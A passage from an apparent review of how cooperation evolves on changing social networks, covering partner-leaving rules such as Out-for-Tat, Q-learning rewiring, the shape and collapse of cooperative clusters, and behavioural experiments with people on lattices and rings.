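Here α is the learning rate, and ΔG is the expected gain from cooperating instead of defecting, summed over the rounds of the episode. Each player gets the donation game payoff plus c. The added c does not affect ΔG because everyone plays the same number of rounds.

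Suppose an episode has two rounds. The first partner cooperates with probability Y, which varies across the population with mean μ and variance Var. If the agent defects in the first round, its next partner is a random one, who cooperates with probability μ on average. If it cooperates, its partner stays with probability Y and a random one arrives with probability 1 − Y. The next partner then cooperates with an average probability of

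E[Y·Y + (1 − Y)μ] = E[Y²] + μ − μ² = μ + Var

Cooperating in the first round costs c but raises the chance of getting help in the second round by Var, which is worth b·Var. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and brings nothing, because the episode is over. The total is

ΔG = b·Var − 2c

For example, suppose half the agents cooperate 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. The mean is 0.5 and every agent is 0.4 away from it, so Var = 0.16. An agent that cooperates first gets a second partner who cooperates with probability 0.66 on average, compared with 0.5 if it defects. Cooperating yields a higher reward than defecting if b > 12.5c.

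The result has the same form as the assortment condition b(p_C − p_D) > c. Cooperating does not affect the first partner and improves the second by Var, so the average improvement per round is Var/2.

Russell and colleagues state that b > 4c is necessary when there are two rounds, but their formula requires b > 8c. In that formula, b·Var − 2c must be positive, and the variance of a probability is at most 1/4, which occurs when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. The condition b > 4c would be right if cooperating had a cost only in the first round.

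If all agents cooperate equally often, Var is zero and ΔG is −2c. Keeping a partner then brings no benefit, because a stranger would cooperate just as often. This is true whether everyone cooperates 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent, and on average both populations drift towards defection. For the same reason, average learning cannot lead to full cooperation under Out-for-Tat. As everyone becomes more cooperative, the differences between agents shrink, and cooperation stops rising once Var has fallen to 2c/b.

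### Keeping defectors together

Russell and colleagues compare Out-for-Tat with its reverse, under which two agents stay together only if both defected. This sounds like a rule that protects defectors. Over two rounds, however, it gives exactly the same incentive to cooperate. In the example with Var = 0.16, the chance that the second partner cooperates depends on the agent's first action as follows:

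| Rule | After cooperating | After defecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay only if both cooperated (Out-for-Tat) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Stay only if both defected | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Always stay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Out-for-Tat lets cooperators keep good partners, and the reverse rule keeps defectors with bad ones. Always staying gives no incentive to cooperate, because agents in this model do not react to their partners' actions. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation between two Q-learners, but it is absent here, so all the benefit comes from the choice of partner.

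Longer episodes make cooperation easier, because there are more rounds in which a good partner is useful. Russell and colleagues' proof implies that under either of the first two rules, cooperating pays on average if

(H − 1)(b·Var − c) > c

With Var = 0.16, this means b > 9.4c for three rounds and b > 6.9c for ten. The true thresholds are lower, because the formula includes only the effect of each action on the next round.

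That later effect depends on how cooperative the agent is. Under Out-for-Tat, an agent that usually defects may win a good partner by cooperating, but it will probably lose that partner in the next round. In an exact calculation of the three-round example, agents who cooperate 90 per cent of the time gain from cooperating if b > 6.5c, but those who cooperate 10 per cent of the time gain only if b > 8.9c. For benefits between these values, the first group becomes more cooperative and the second becomes less cooperative. Under the reverse rule the two thresholds swap, so the incentive is strongest for agents who seldom cooperate.

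Cooperation here depends on the assumption that agents cannot tell the last round from the others and therefore cooperate with the same probability in every round. If they could tell, they would learn to defect in the last round. With two rounds, nobody would then have a reason to cooperate in the first one to keep a partner.

### How chance creates differences

The condition describes average learning, but a single agent learns from one episode at a time, with whatever partners it happened to meet. All rewards in the model are zero or positive, so taking an action either makes an agent more likely to repeat it or leaves its probability unchanged, as with the visits in Skyrms and Pemantle's model. An agent that happens to cooperate with good partners a few times becomes more cooperative, while another that started out the same becomes less so. These chance differences between agents create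 the variance that Out-for-Tat depends on.

Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents over 5 million episodes of two rounds, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. In one set of runs, the initial variance was 0.05, below the threshold of 2c/b (about 0.067), so cooperation should have fallen at first if agents had followed the average. But under both Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into a group that nearly always cooperated and a group that nearly always defected. Defection took over under the other two rules, which shows that chance differences are not enough without a suitable rule for leaving partners.

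A higher learning rate gives chance more influence, because agents react more strongly to each episode. When every agent started by cooperating half the time, a group of cooperators formed at the higher learning rate but not at the lower one. The usual advice for reward learners on fixed networks, where a small learning rate often helps cooperation, does not apply here. However, the two results concern different rules, and learners on fixed networks, unlike those who choose their partners, do not need differences between agents to make leaving worthwhile.

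Russell and colleagues prove that the model with chance has at least one long-run distribution. They expect such distributions to concentrate at full cooperation and full defection, in shares that depend on where the population starts. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* is also consistent with a split population. It concludes from an experiment and a theoretical model that cooperators and defectors can coexist when players leave partners who defect. So Out-for-Tat should sustain some cooperation but need not eliminate defectors. The benefit in these simulations was 30 times the cost, far more than in most of the games above.

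### Learning when to cut a tie

A network differs from a series of random pairings because each agent has several partners at once. Weng and Lee, in *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, let agents on scale-free networks learn both how to treat each neighbour and when to leave one. Some parts of the process are learned and others are fixed in advance:

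| Decision | How the agent makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to help a neighbour | Learned, with a separate Q-table for each neighbour |
| Which ties it may cut | Fixed: only those where it cooperated and the neighbour defected |
| Whether to cut such a tie | Learned, from the total reward since the last review |
| Whom to connect to next | Fixed: agents who mostly cooperate look for others who do, and defectors look for defectors |

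The separate tables let an agent help one neighbour and refuse another. For each tie, the agent's state is whether neither, one or both of the two cooperated in the last round. With this state, an agent can learn win-stay, lose-shift, which means defecting after only one of the two cooperated and cooperating otherwise. It can't learn tit-for-tat, because the state does not record which of the two cooperated.

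Agents choose actions in every round but review their ties only once every RC rounds. A large RC therefore means slow rewiring, or a small W. The games have T = 1 + D and S = −D, which makes them donation games with b/c = 1 + 1/D. Weng and Lee simulated 50,000 agents with an average of four neighbours for 10 million rounds and found three regimes:

| Rounds between reviews (RC) | Cooperation |
|---|---|
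| 1 | Above 90 per cent in most games with b/c above about 6.6, and lower in harsher ones |
| 100 | Much lower, especially when b/c is below about 7.7 |
| 10,000 | Partly recovers when b/c is high, but stays low in harsher games |

Weng and Lee describe the first regime as permissive and the last as patient. At intermediate values of RC, ties may change at a bad time for learning. An agent that can leave a defector after one round does so before learning to defect. After 100 rounds of exploitation, it has probably stopped cooperating with that neighbour, and the rules then no longer allow it to cut the tie. At RC = 10,000, ties last long enough for two neighbours to learn mutual cooperation if the game is mild. This explanation fits the model's rules, but Weng and Lee did not test it directly.

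With RC = 1, the hubs here moved to full cooperation, whereas hubs in Ku and colleagues' simulations of Q-learners on fixed scale-free networks almost always defected. A hub in the earlier model had to take the same action towards all its neighbours, but here it can cooperate with those who cooperate and leave the others. At RC = 100, cooperation fell most among agents with few neighbours.

Agents that treat each neighbour separately could sustain some cooperation even without rewiring, because their γ of 0.9 is well above the two-player threshold for win-stay, lose-shift, which is at most 0.3 in these games. With RC = 10,000, the setting closest to a fixed network, cooperation stayed low in the harsher games, so fast rewiring does seem to increase cooperation there. A comparison with a network that never changed would have shown by how much.

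### How much of the benefit comes from learning?

Weng and Lee also separated the decision to cut a tie from the choice of a new partner, in a game with b/c of about 6.6. In some simulations, agents cut ties with a fixed probability of 0.1 and then looked for a cooperator. With RC = 1, this led to nearly complete cooperation, although the agents learned nothing about their ties. The advantage disappeared as rewiring became slower.

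In other simulations, agents learned when to cut a tie but picked the new partner at random. Cooperation remained high at most rewiring speeds, with a dip at RC = 100, so learning when to leave can help even without a good way to choose the next partner. It seems to matter most when agents have few chances to rewire, while a good rule for choosing new partners seems to matter most when they have many.

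When agents had both advantages, cooperation stayed above 80 per cent for every RC. This is hard to reconcile with the main simulations, where cooperation fell sharply at RC = 100 for similar payoffs under one of the same rule combinations. So the evidence that learned rewiring works at any speed is weaker than the evidence that it works well when ties change fast.

Weng and Lee then replaced Q-learning with the Bush–Mosteller rule for deciding whether to cut a tie. These agents cooperated more than agents who rewired at random but less than those who used Q-learning, particularly at intermediate speeds. Weng and Lee attribute the gap to Q-learning's ability to take future rewards into account. But the Bush–Mosteller agents made random decisions with probability 0.2 and the Q-learners with probability 0.02, so some of the gap may come from this difference in randomness.

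### Learning the rule itself

Selfish learners can learn Out-for-Tat without having it imposed on them. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) let agents learn both how to play and whether to stay with a partner or take a random new one. The agents discovered tit-for-tat and Out-for-Tat, along with some new rules that also sustain cooperation.

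Agents have an incentive to learn Out-for-Tat even without concern for the population as a whole, because leaving a defector benefits the agent who leaves whenever strangers are better partners on average. This condition can fail when most agents looking for partners are defectors.

In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), agents know nothing about a new partner. They learned to stay after the first interactions whatever their partner did, and only later began to leave defectors and stay with cooperators. Staying at first makes sense if strangers tend to defect when they meet, as the title suggests. An agent that left at once would probably just meet another stranger who defected, while one that stayed could find out whether its partner would cooperate later. An early defection would then be weak evidence of how a partner will behave, and leaving as soon as a partner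 defects, as strict Out-for-Tat does, would break up pairs that might have gone on to cooperate.

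## What shape do cooperative clusters take, and why do some collapse?

A cooperative cluster is a group of cooperators who have more ties to one another than expected by chance. Clusters of the same size can have different patterns of ties, and these patterns affect how much members earn and what happens when one defects.

### Measuring a cluster

In an example network of six agents, four cooperate (A, B, C and D) and two defect (E and F). The seven ties are A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and F–A. A, B and C form a triangle, D is tied to C, and E and F link D back to A.

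| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Cooperators who can reach one another through cooperators | 4 |
| Share of ties between two cooperators | 4 of 7 ties | 0.57 |
| Assortment (p_C − p_D) | 8/10 − 2/4 | 0.30 |
| Clustering coefficient | (1/3 + 1 + 1/3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 | 0.28 |

Six of the 15 possible pairs consist of two cooperators, so random ties would give a share of 0.40 in the second row. Assortment counts each tie twice, once from each end. Eight of the cooperators' ten tie ends lead to other cooperators, compared with two of the defectors' four.

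If a tie between A and D replaces the one between A and C, the four cooperators form a ring. No triangles remain, so the clustering coefficient falls to zero, but the other three measures stay the same.

In the original network with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn an average of 1.4 per tie and defectors earn 1.5, because assortment is just below the required one third. But cooperators average 2.5 ties and defectors average 2, so cooperators earn 3.5 in total and defectors earn 3. Agents who compare total payoffs may therefore copy cooperators even when assortment is too low.

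### A core of cooperators

This difference in the number of ties is the main advantage of cooperators under the rule that Bara and colleagues studied, in which agents always befriend cooperators and always drop defectors. Let s be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The average weight of the tie between i and j, meaning the share of the time that they have one, settles at

(s_i + s_j)/2

A tie's expected weight settles at 1 for two cooperators, 1/2 for a mixed pair and 0 for two defectors. The starting network soon stops mattering, because the gap between a tie's expected weight and its final value shrinks by 63 per cent in the time it takes to review each pair once on average.

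Cooperators form a core in which all of them have ties to one another, with defectors at the edge. With 15 cooperators and five defectors, a cooperator has 16.5 ties on average and a defector has 7.5. About 74 per cent of ties join two cooperators, compared with the 55 per cent expected by chance. Yet assortment is negative, at −0.15, because only 85 per cent of a cooperator's ties lead to other cooperators, while all of a defector's ties lead to cooperators. Defectors always earn more per tie in this structure, so cooperators can earn more overall only by having more ties.

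Suppose there are two large groups, with m cooperators and m defectors. Their payoffs are:

- cooperator: m(b − c) − (m/2)c = m(b − 1.5c)
- defector: (m/2)b

Cooperators earn more if b > 3c. With a share x of cooperators instead of one half, the condition becomes

x > c/(b − c)

At b = 5c, cooperators earn more once they make up a quarter of the population.

If the agents also imitate one another, the core and periphery do not last. Bara and colleagues point out that the population ends up either as a complete network of cooperators or as defectors with no ties.

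### One shared level of cooperation

*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, by Benedict Russell, Andrew Nugent and Jacques Bara, applies the same rule to agents that can cooperate partially, with a level of cooperation x between 0 and 1. Ties adjust immediately, so agents with levels x and y have a tie of weight (x + y)/2. Each agent moves its level towards those of its neighbours, and faster towards neighbours who earn more. The model is called mean-field because it tracks the distribution of levels in a very large population instead of each agent's level.

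Russell, Nugent and Bara prove that without noise all agents end up at the same level. Suppose a share w starts at full cooperation and the rest at full defection. If payoffs have no influence, the final level is

√(w(1 + w)/2)

For w = 0.5 this is 0.61, which is above one half because cooperators have stronger ties and so more influence on others. If payoffs do matter and each group makes up more than c/(b − c) of the population, stronger selection raises the final level, which approaches full cooperation. Both groups can be that large only if b > 3c.

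The same threshold applies once everyone has nearly the same level. If all others cooperate at level m, an agent at level x earns, for each of them,

(x + m)/2 × (bm − cx)

A higher x strengthens an agent's ties but raises its cost on each one. With m = 0.5, b = 5 and c = 1, an agent with x = 0.5 earns 1 and an agent with x = 0.6 earns 1.045. With b = 2, the same increase in x lowers the payoff from 0.25 to 0.22. In general, a small increase in x raises the payoff if b > 3c, whatever the current level.

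Without noise, nobody tries a new level after the population has converged, so the population cannot take advantage of this. Russell, Nugent and Bara therefore added small random changes to each agent's level. In simulations with b = 3c, the initial cooperators and defectors first moved towards each other, and then the whole population became more cooperative. The levels settled into a distribution centred near 0.8, whereas on a fixed complete network they settled near full defection. For b below 3c, the distribution peaked at roughly 1/√(β(3c − b)), where β is the intensity of selection. With b = 2 and c = 1, this gives 0.5 for β = 4 and 0.2 for β = 25.

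Their proofs don't cover the case they simulated. They prove that a stable distribution of cooperation levels exists if the variance of the noise, σ², is above 4, but the simulations use a σ² of 0.01. Levels run from 0 to 1, so a variance of 4 per unit of time spreads the agents almost evenly across the scale, and the model's equations then imply an average level between 0.46 and 0.54. The proof that small disturbances die out also requires strong noise. The evidence for lasting cooperation near 0.8 therefore comes from the simulations.

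### Growth, invasion and collapse

Cooperators can also build a dense network without anyone choosing partners by their behaviour. Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011), in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, simulated 100 agents. In each step, a newcomer arrives and a random agent leaves. The newcomer picks a role model, with high-payoff agents more likely to be picked, and copies its strategy, except for a small chance of a mutation to the other one. It then forms a tie to the role model with probability p, and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q. Agents do not change their strategy or cut ties after they arrive.

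The main example has b/c = 3, p = 0.6, q = 0.85 and a mutation rate of one in 10,000. A newcomer whose role model has 20 neighbours gets 0.6 + 0.85 × 20 = 17.6 ties on average. The agent who leaves takes an average number of ties with it, so the network becomes denser only if role models have clearly more ties than average. This can happen among cooperators, because agents with more ties earn more and newcomers prefer to copy them. Defectors surrounded by defectors all earn nothing, so newcomers pick role models at random and the average number of ties falls to about p/(1 − q), which is 4 here.

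Cooperators in a dense network are attractive to copy, but a defector there earns even more. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with 30 cooperating neighbours earns 60 and a defector in the same position earns 90. Newcomers choose an agent in proportion to 1.01 raised to the power of its payoff, so they are 35 per cent more likely to choose the defector. If both agents had only five cooperating neighbours, the difference would be 5 per cent.

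Once a mutant defector gains a foothold, the network goes through a cycle:

1. Newcomers copy the defector's strategy and many of its ties, and defectors spread quickly while the network is still dense.
2. After defectors have taken over, payoffs fall and the network gradually breaks into small pieces.
3. A mutant cooperator appears. It earns no more than the defectors around it, so it usually dies out, but occasionally a newcomer copies it and forms a tie to it.
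4. The two cooperators now help each other and attract more newcomers. The number of cooperators and the size of the largest connected group grow together until the network is dense again.

Cavaliere and colleagues compare this to the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Cooperating cells produce an adhesive that holds a film of cells together. Mutants that do not produce it can spread until the film breaks up, and the remaining cooperators may later rebuild it.

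The probability of copying a role model's ties has a large effect on how often the population switches between cooperation and defection:

| Chance of copying each tie (q) | Network and outcome for b/c = 3, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Very few ties, whichever strategy is common |
| 0.6 | Cooperators live in separate groups; switches are about 100 times rarer than at 0.3 or 0.75, but payoffs are low |
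| 0.75 to 0.9 | Cooperators form dense networks, which defectors sometimes invade |
| Close to 1 | Even defectors have many ties, and defection prevails |

Total payoff was highest close to the value of q at which switches were most frequent. Populations with fewer ties collapsed less often but earned less overall, because more ties let cooperators help one another more, and the gains during good periods outweighed the losses from collapses.

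Cooperation can therefore be favoured on average and still collapse repeatedly. For weak selection, rare mutations and a large population of N agents, Cavaliere and colleagues found that cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run if

b/c > (3 + 3ν + ν²)/(2ν + ν²), where ν = N(1 − q)

With N = 100 and q = 0.85, ν is 15 and the critical ratio is 1.07, well below the ratio of 3 in the main example. At q = 0.99, the critical ratio rises to 2.33. The formula does not depend on p, and it gives only the long-run average, not how often the population switches.

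The changing network may not cause the switching. *Instability in Evolutionary Games* (2012) uses simplified models to show that imitation and mutation are enough to produce such instability, and any small population of imitators with rare mutations will occasionally switch. But the changing network does explain why the number of ties rises and falls with cooperation, and why copying more ties can make collapses more frequent.

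In Cavaliere and colleagues' model, p and q are fixed, so agents cannot evolve towards a safer or more dangerous network. Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, let the way agents form ties evolve too. Agents either inherit social ties from a parent or make them at random. Cooperation evolved when they made few random ties, but once it was common, selection favoured making more of them, and cooperation collapsed. Selection probably favoured them because a random partner is likely to cooperate when nearly everyone does, so each agent gains from extra ties even though they make the group easier to exploit. A penalty for having ties could prevent the collapse, but it could also cancel some or all of the benefits of cooperation.

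Cooperation may show warning signs before it collapses. In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016), a single defector entered a cooperative network while conditions gradually changed. As the risk of collapse rose, unsuccessful defectors took longer to disappear. A community might therefore become more fragile while its share of cooperators remains high.

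### Leaders and cascades

A network can also depend heavily on a few agents. In *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*, Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel simulated 10,000 agents with an average of eight ties each. As in their 2004 model, each agent copies its most successful neighbour, an agent leaves a partner to look for a new one only when both are defectors, and S = 0.

A searching defector sometimes finds a cooperator who earns more than it does. It copies the cooperator, who now has one more cooperating neighbour and is even more attractive to copy. Through this process, a few cooperators become leaders with far more ties than anyone else:

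| Temptation to defect (T) | Ties of the leading cooperator | Its payoff | Ties of the best-connected defector | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| 1.55 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 11.8 | 18.3 |
| 1.95 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 14.0 | 27.4 |

Leaders are unusual among cooperators. In *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks*, Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues (2007) found that over 90 per cent of agents cooperated, but defectors earned more on average. They call most of these cooperators "conformists", who earn less than some neighbour but copy a cooperator. In one of their examples, a defector earns 2.6 from two cooperating neighbours. One neighbour earns 1 but keeps cooperating because it is also linked to a cooperator who earns 3. The other neighbour earns 2 and has no such link, so it copies the defector.

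The network is stable only if every cooperator with a defecting neighbour also has a cooperating neighbour who earns more than that defector. These ties between cooperators form chains that lead up to the leaders. A leader switches to defection if it gains a defecting neighbour who earns more than it does, and the agents below it in the chain may then switch too.

The effect is so large because a leader's defection spreads through its neighbours. In a game with T = 1.75, a leader with 57 cooperating neighbours earns 57 while it cooperates. If it defects, it earns about 100 in the next round, before its neighbours have reacted. Each neighbour then copies it, unless that neighbour is also linked to someone even richer. Those who copy it pass defection on to their own neighbours, while the leader's payoff drops because its neighbours no longer cooperate.

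Eguíluz and colleagues forced the leading cooperator to defect after the network had settled. Cooperation collapsed, went through large swings and then recovered, starting from a few cooperators who still had high payoffs. Defectors looking for new partners found these cooperators and copied them, and new leaders emerged. In Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations, changing a non-leader's action usually had only a brief effect.

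Cooperation does not always recover, because once no cooperators remain, agents have nobody to copy it from. With T = 1.6 and slow rewiring, 6 per cent of runs with 10,000 agents ended in full defection, compared with 80 per cent with 1,000 agents. Smaller populations are less likely to have a group of cooperators surviving elsewhere in the network.

The cascades depend on agents copying the highest earner and comparing total payoffs. If agents compared average payoffs, leaders would lose their influence, as cooperating hubs do on fixed networks. Eguíluz and colleagues also suggest that cascades might be smaller if cooperators could leave defectors, which their rule did not allow.

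### When density protects a cluster

If ten cooperators are all tied to one another, with b = 3 and c = 1, an outside defector tied to five of them earns 15. Each of those five earns 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, so they have no reason to copy the defector. It would need ties to at least six cooperators to earn more than the ones it exploits.

A member who starts to defect is far more dangerous, because it already has nine ties. It earns 9 × 3 = 27, while each of the others earns 8 × 2 − 1 = 15. If everyone copies the highest earner they can see, the whole group defects in the next round.

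The damage would be smaller if the ten cooperators formed a ring with only two ties each. A member who defected would earn 6, and its two neighbours would copy it. The next cooperator on each side would then have a defecting neighbour earning 3 and a cooperating neighbour earning 4, so it would keep cooperating, and defection would stop at three agents. However, members of the ring would earn only 4 each before the defection, compared with 18 in the dense group.

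Fast rewiring can give the dense group high payoffs and also protect it from defectors. When agents befriend cooperators and drop defectors, the new defector is soon tied to the others only half the time. It then earns an average of 9 × 0.5 × 3 = 13.5, while each cooperator earns 16 − 0.5 = 15.5. Density therefore helps if members drop a defector before they start to copy it. In Cavaliere and colleagues' model, members cannot drop anyone, and a newcomer that defects can start with most of a successful agent's ties.

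Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, studied agents who can leave both cooperators and defectors. The agents imitate by the replicator rule, corrected for differences in the number of neighbours. Each agent also keeps a level of trust in each neighbour, which rises when the neighbour cooperates and falls when it defects. Agents with low average trust tend to drop a neighbour they distrust, although that neighbour can sometimes prevent it. They usually find a replacement through a neighbour they trust.

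In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, cooperators formed dense clusters, often around an agent with many ties. Clusters of defectors dissolved because their members kept looking for better partners, and the network became almost random. Faster rewiring made cooperation more common. In a stag hunt where half of a well-mixed population would have to cooperate at the start for cooperation to take over, about half of the runs reached full cooperation when rewiring was slow, and nearly all did when it was fast.

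Pestelacci and colleagues argue that dense clusters protect cooperators from defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, more agents had very many ties when the payoffs made cooperation harder to reach, which fits this explanation. But dense triangles can also be a by-product of agents finding partners through their neighbours. Eguíluz and colleagues' original model had hardly more clustering than a random network, yet cooperation was high. When they let agents choose 1 per cent of new partners from their neighbours' neighbours, clustering rose about a hundredfold, with little effect on most other results. Pestelacci and colleagues' simulations also had no mutations, so no one could start to defect once everyone cooperated. The simulations therefore did not test whether members of a cluster would leave a new defector in time.

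## Do people on networks behave as the models say?

The models assume a rule for how agents revise their actions, and the outcome often depends on the rule. Experiments can show what people do when nobody gives them one. In a typical experiment, each participant has a position in a network and sees only their own neighbours. In every round they cooperate or defect, usually making one choice for all neighbours, and they earn real money for their points. Experimenters isolate the effect of the network by comparing people who keep the same neighbours with people whom the computer moves to new positions every round.

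### People on a lattice

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, copied Nowak and May's simulation as closely as they could. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. A player earned 7 cents from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 cents by defecting against a cooperator, and nothing from a defector. In normalised payoffs, T was 1.43 and S was 0. Players saw what their neighbours had done and earned, and they did not know when each part would end. The same people played all three parts:

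| Part | Neighbours | Rounds | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 47 | Above 50% | About 20% |
| 2 | Reshuffled every round | 60 | About 20% | About 20% |
| 3 | Fixed, in new positions | 58 | 32% | About 20% |

The fixed lattice raised cooperation at first but made little difference after about 25 rounds. Grujić and colleagues also simulated unconditional imitation on the same lattice with the same payoffs. The simulations ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, never the low but steady level that people reached.

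Arne Traulsen and colleagues had already found that people with four fixed neighbours and b/c = 3 cooperated no more than people whose neighbours changed. Their games lasted only about as long as the initial decline in Madrid, so cooperation may not have settled. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* compares 15 groups with fixed neighbours to 10 groups with reshuffled neighbours, 400 people in all. The two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how much people cooperated or in how they revised their choices.

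In models, cooperation has a better chance on networks where some people have many more neighbours than others, because imitators can copy a cooperating hub. In 2012, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested this with 625 high-school students on a lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours varied. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 35 per cent on both networks.

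### A fixed network that helped

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had used payoffs for which theory predicts that cooperation will fail. Traulsen and colleagues, for example, used a b/c of 3, which was below the number of neighbours and so did not meet Ohtsuki's condition, b/c > k. In the Madrid game, which was not a donation game, greed and fear add up to 0.43, but with eight neighbours theory predicts cooperation only if the sum is below 2/7, or 0.29.

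Rand and colleagues put people on rings where each had one, two or three neighbours on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour. In a laboratory experiment with 109 participants, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 6 and each person had two neighbours in total (k = 2). Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high among people with fixed neighbours and declined among those the computer reshuffled.

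Rand and colleagues then recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games and tested all nine combinations of b/c and k, with each set to 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations with b/c above k, cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game. In the other six, including those where b/c equalled k, it kept falling. Cooperation also declined when people were reshuffled, even with b/c above k. The difference between the conditions remained after they controlled for b/c.

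Clusters formed as the theory predicts. Assortment was clearly positive when b/c was above k and close to zero otherwise. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators when b/c was low, but not when it was high.

People also broke up clusters of cooperators less often when b/c was above k. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent otherwise. Such switches work like mutations in a model of imitation, because the player adopts an action that no neighbour is using. At a rate of 5.1 per cent, they raise the theoretical threshold for b/c from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 with four. Both thresholds are still below the b/c that Rand and colleagues used.

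The large experiment with high-school students is harder to explain. It had the same normalised payoffs as the Madrid game, but each player on the lattice had only four neighbours, so cooperation should have done well if greed and fear were below 0.67, which they were. Rand and colleagues reply that the experiment used only one network of each kind, and that teenagers may have experimented more. The first point is serious, because 625 people who influence one another count as a single observation of how a lattice behaves. Even so, the failure of cooperation at these payoffs remains unexplained.

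The success of the condition b/c > k also does not show that people imitate. Cooperating costs kc and each cooperating neighbour gives back b, so when the condition holds, one cooperating neighbour more than covers the cost. In the experiment with k = 4, cooperating cost 40 points, so one cooperating neighbour left a cooperator with a gain of 20 when b was 60 and with nothing when b was 40. Rand and colleagues point out that people may cooperate as long as it doesn't leave them worse off than if everyone defected. A Bush–Mosteller learner with an aspiration of zero has the same threshold, and it does not use its neighbours' payoffs. Several earlier experiments hid neighbours' payoffs, which would have prevented payoff-based imitation, but their b/c was also too low. A better test would hide payoffs while keeping b/c above k.

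### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Direct evidence for imitation is weak. In the Madrid experiment, more than 70 per cent of choices matched what the most successful person in the neighbourhood had done, but with only two actions, many choices match by chance. Grujić and colleagues therefore moved each player's sequence of choices to a random position on the lattice, repeated this a thousand times, and found similar rates of apparent copying. No player reported copying the best neighbour in the questionnaire afterwards. A decade later, *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) still described the evidence that people copy more successful opponents as little to none.

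Many people are instead conditional cooperators, who respond to what their neighbours did in the last round. Grujić and colleagues found that people's choices also depended on their own last action, and called this pattern moody conditional cooperation. In the second game on a fixed lattice, people who had just cooperated were more likely than not to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected seldom cooperated, and were if anything slightly less likely to do so when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

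In the first game, 125 of the 169 players were conditional cooperators, 41 always or mostly defected, and 3 always or mostly cooperated. In the second fixed game, the numbers were 91, 69 and 9. A simulation in which everyone followed the same average rule reproduced the overall level of cooperation, but only a simulation with a mixture of types reproduced how much earnings and cooperation varied between players.

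Data from Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, make it possible to put numbers on this behaviour. They recruited 1,529 people for a game with b/c = 2, in which ties changed at different speeds. If m is the share of a person's neighbours who cooperated, their fitted probabilities of switching are

cooperator to defector: 1/(1 + exp(−2.06 + 4.94m))

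defector to cooperator: 1/(1 + exp(2.15 − 2.50m))

This gives the following chances of cooperating in the next round:

| Neighbours who cooperated | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 10% |
| A quarter | 30% | 18% |
| Half | 60% | 29% |
| Three quarters | 84% | 43% |
| All | 95% | 59% |

If people met at random and all followed these probabilities, with half of them cooperating at first, 40 per cent of cooperators would stop and only 29 per cent of defectors would start. Cooperation would keep falling until about 16 per cent cooperated, when equal numbers would stop and start. The calculation ignores differences between people, but it shows how conditional cooperation can produce a steady decline that levels off above zero, much as in Madrid.

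Such behaviour means that the shape of the network has little effect on cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulates a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators based on experimental data. In the simulations, cooperation is the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. This would explain why the high-school students did no better on the uneven network. A hub earns a lot when its neighbours cooperate, but those earnings don't help its strategy spread if people don't copy high earners.

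Seeing neighbours' earnings may still affect whether cooperation spreads. In Shirado and colleagues' data, defectors were more likely to start cooperating when their neighbours cooperated, but in Madrid they were not. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe a similar contrast in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. In three earlier experiments where people saw their neighbours' earnings, defection spread between neighbours on fixed networks but cooperation did not. In an experiment that hid those earnings, both spread. Jordan and colleagues suggest that defectors with cooperating neighbours may be inclined to cooperate too, but decide against it when they see that defectors earn more. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

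### Can reward learning explain the moods?

A person who looks like a conditional cooperator may only be reacting to their own earnings, which depend on what the neighbours do. A learner following the Bush–Mosteller rule can look like a conditional cooperator without knowing what its neighbours did. In the earlier example with two neighbours and b = 6, a learner that had just cooperated was more likely to cooperate again when more of its neighbours had cooperated. A learner that had just defected was less likely to cooperate when more of them had, because defecting against cooperators is rewarding and the rule repeats rewarding actions.

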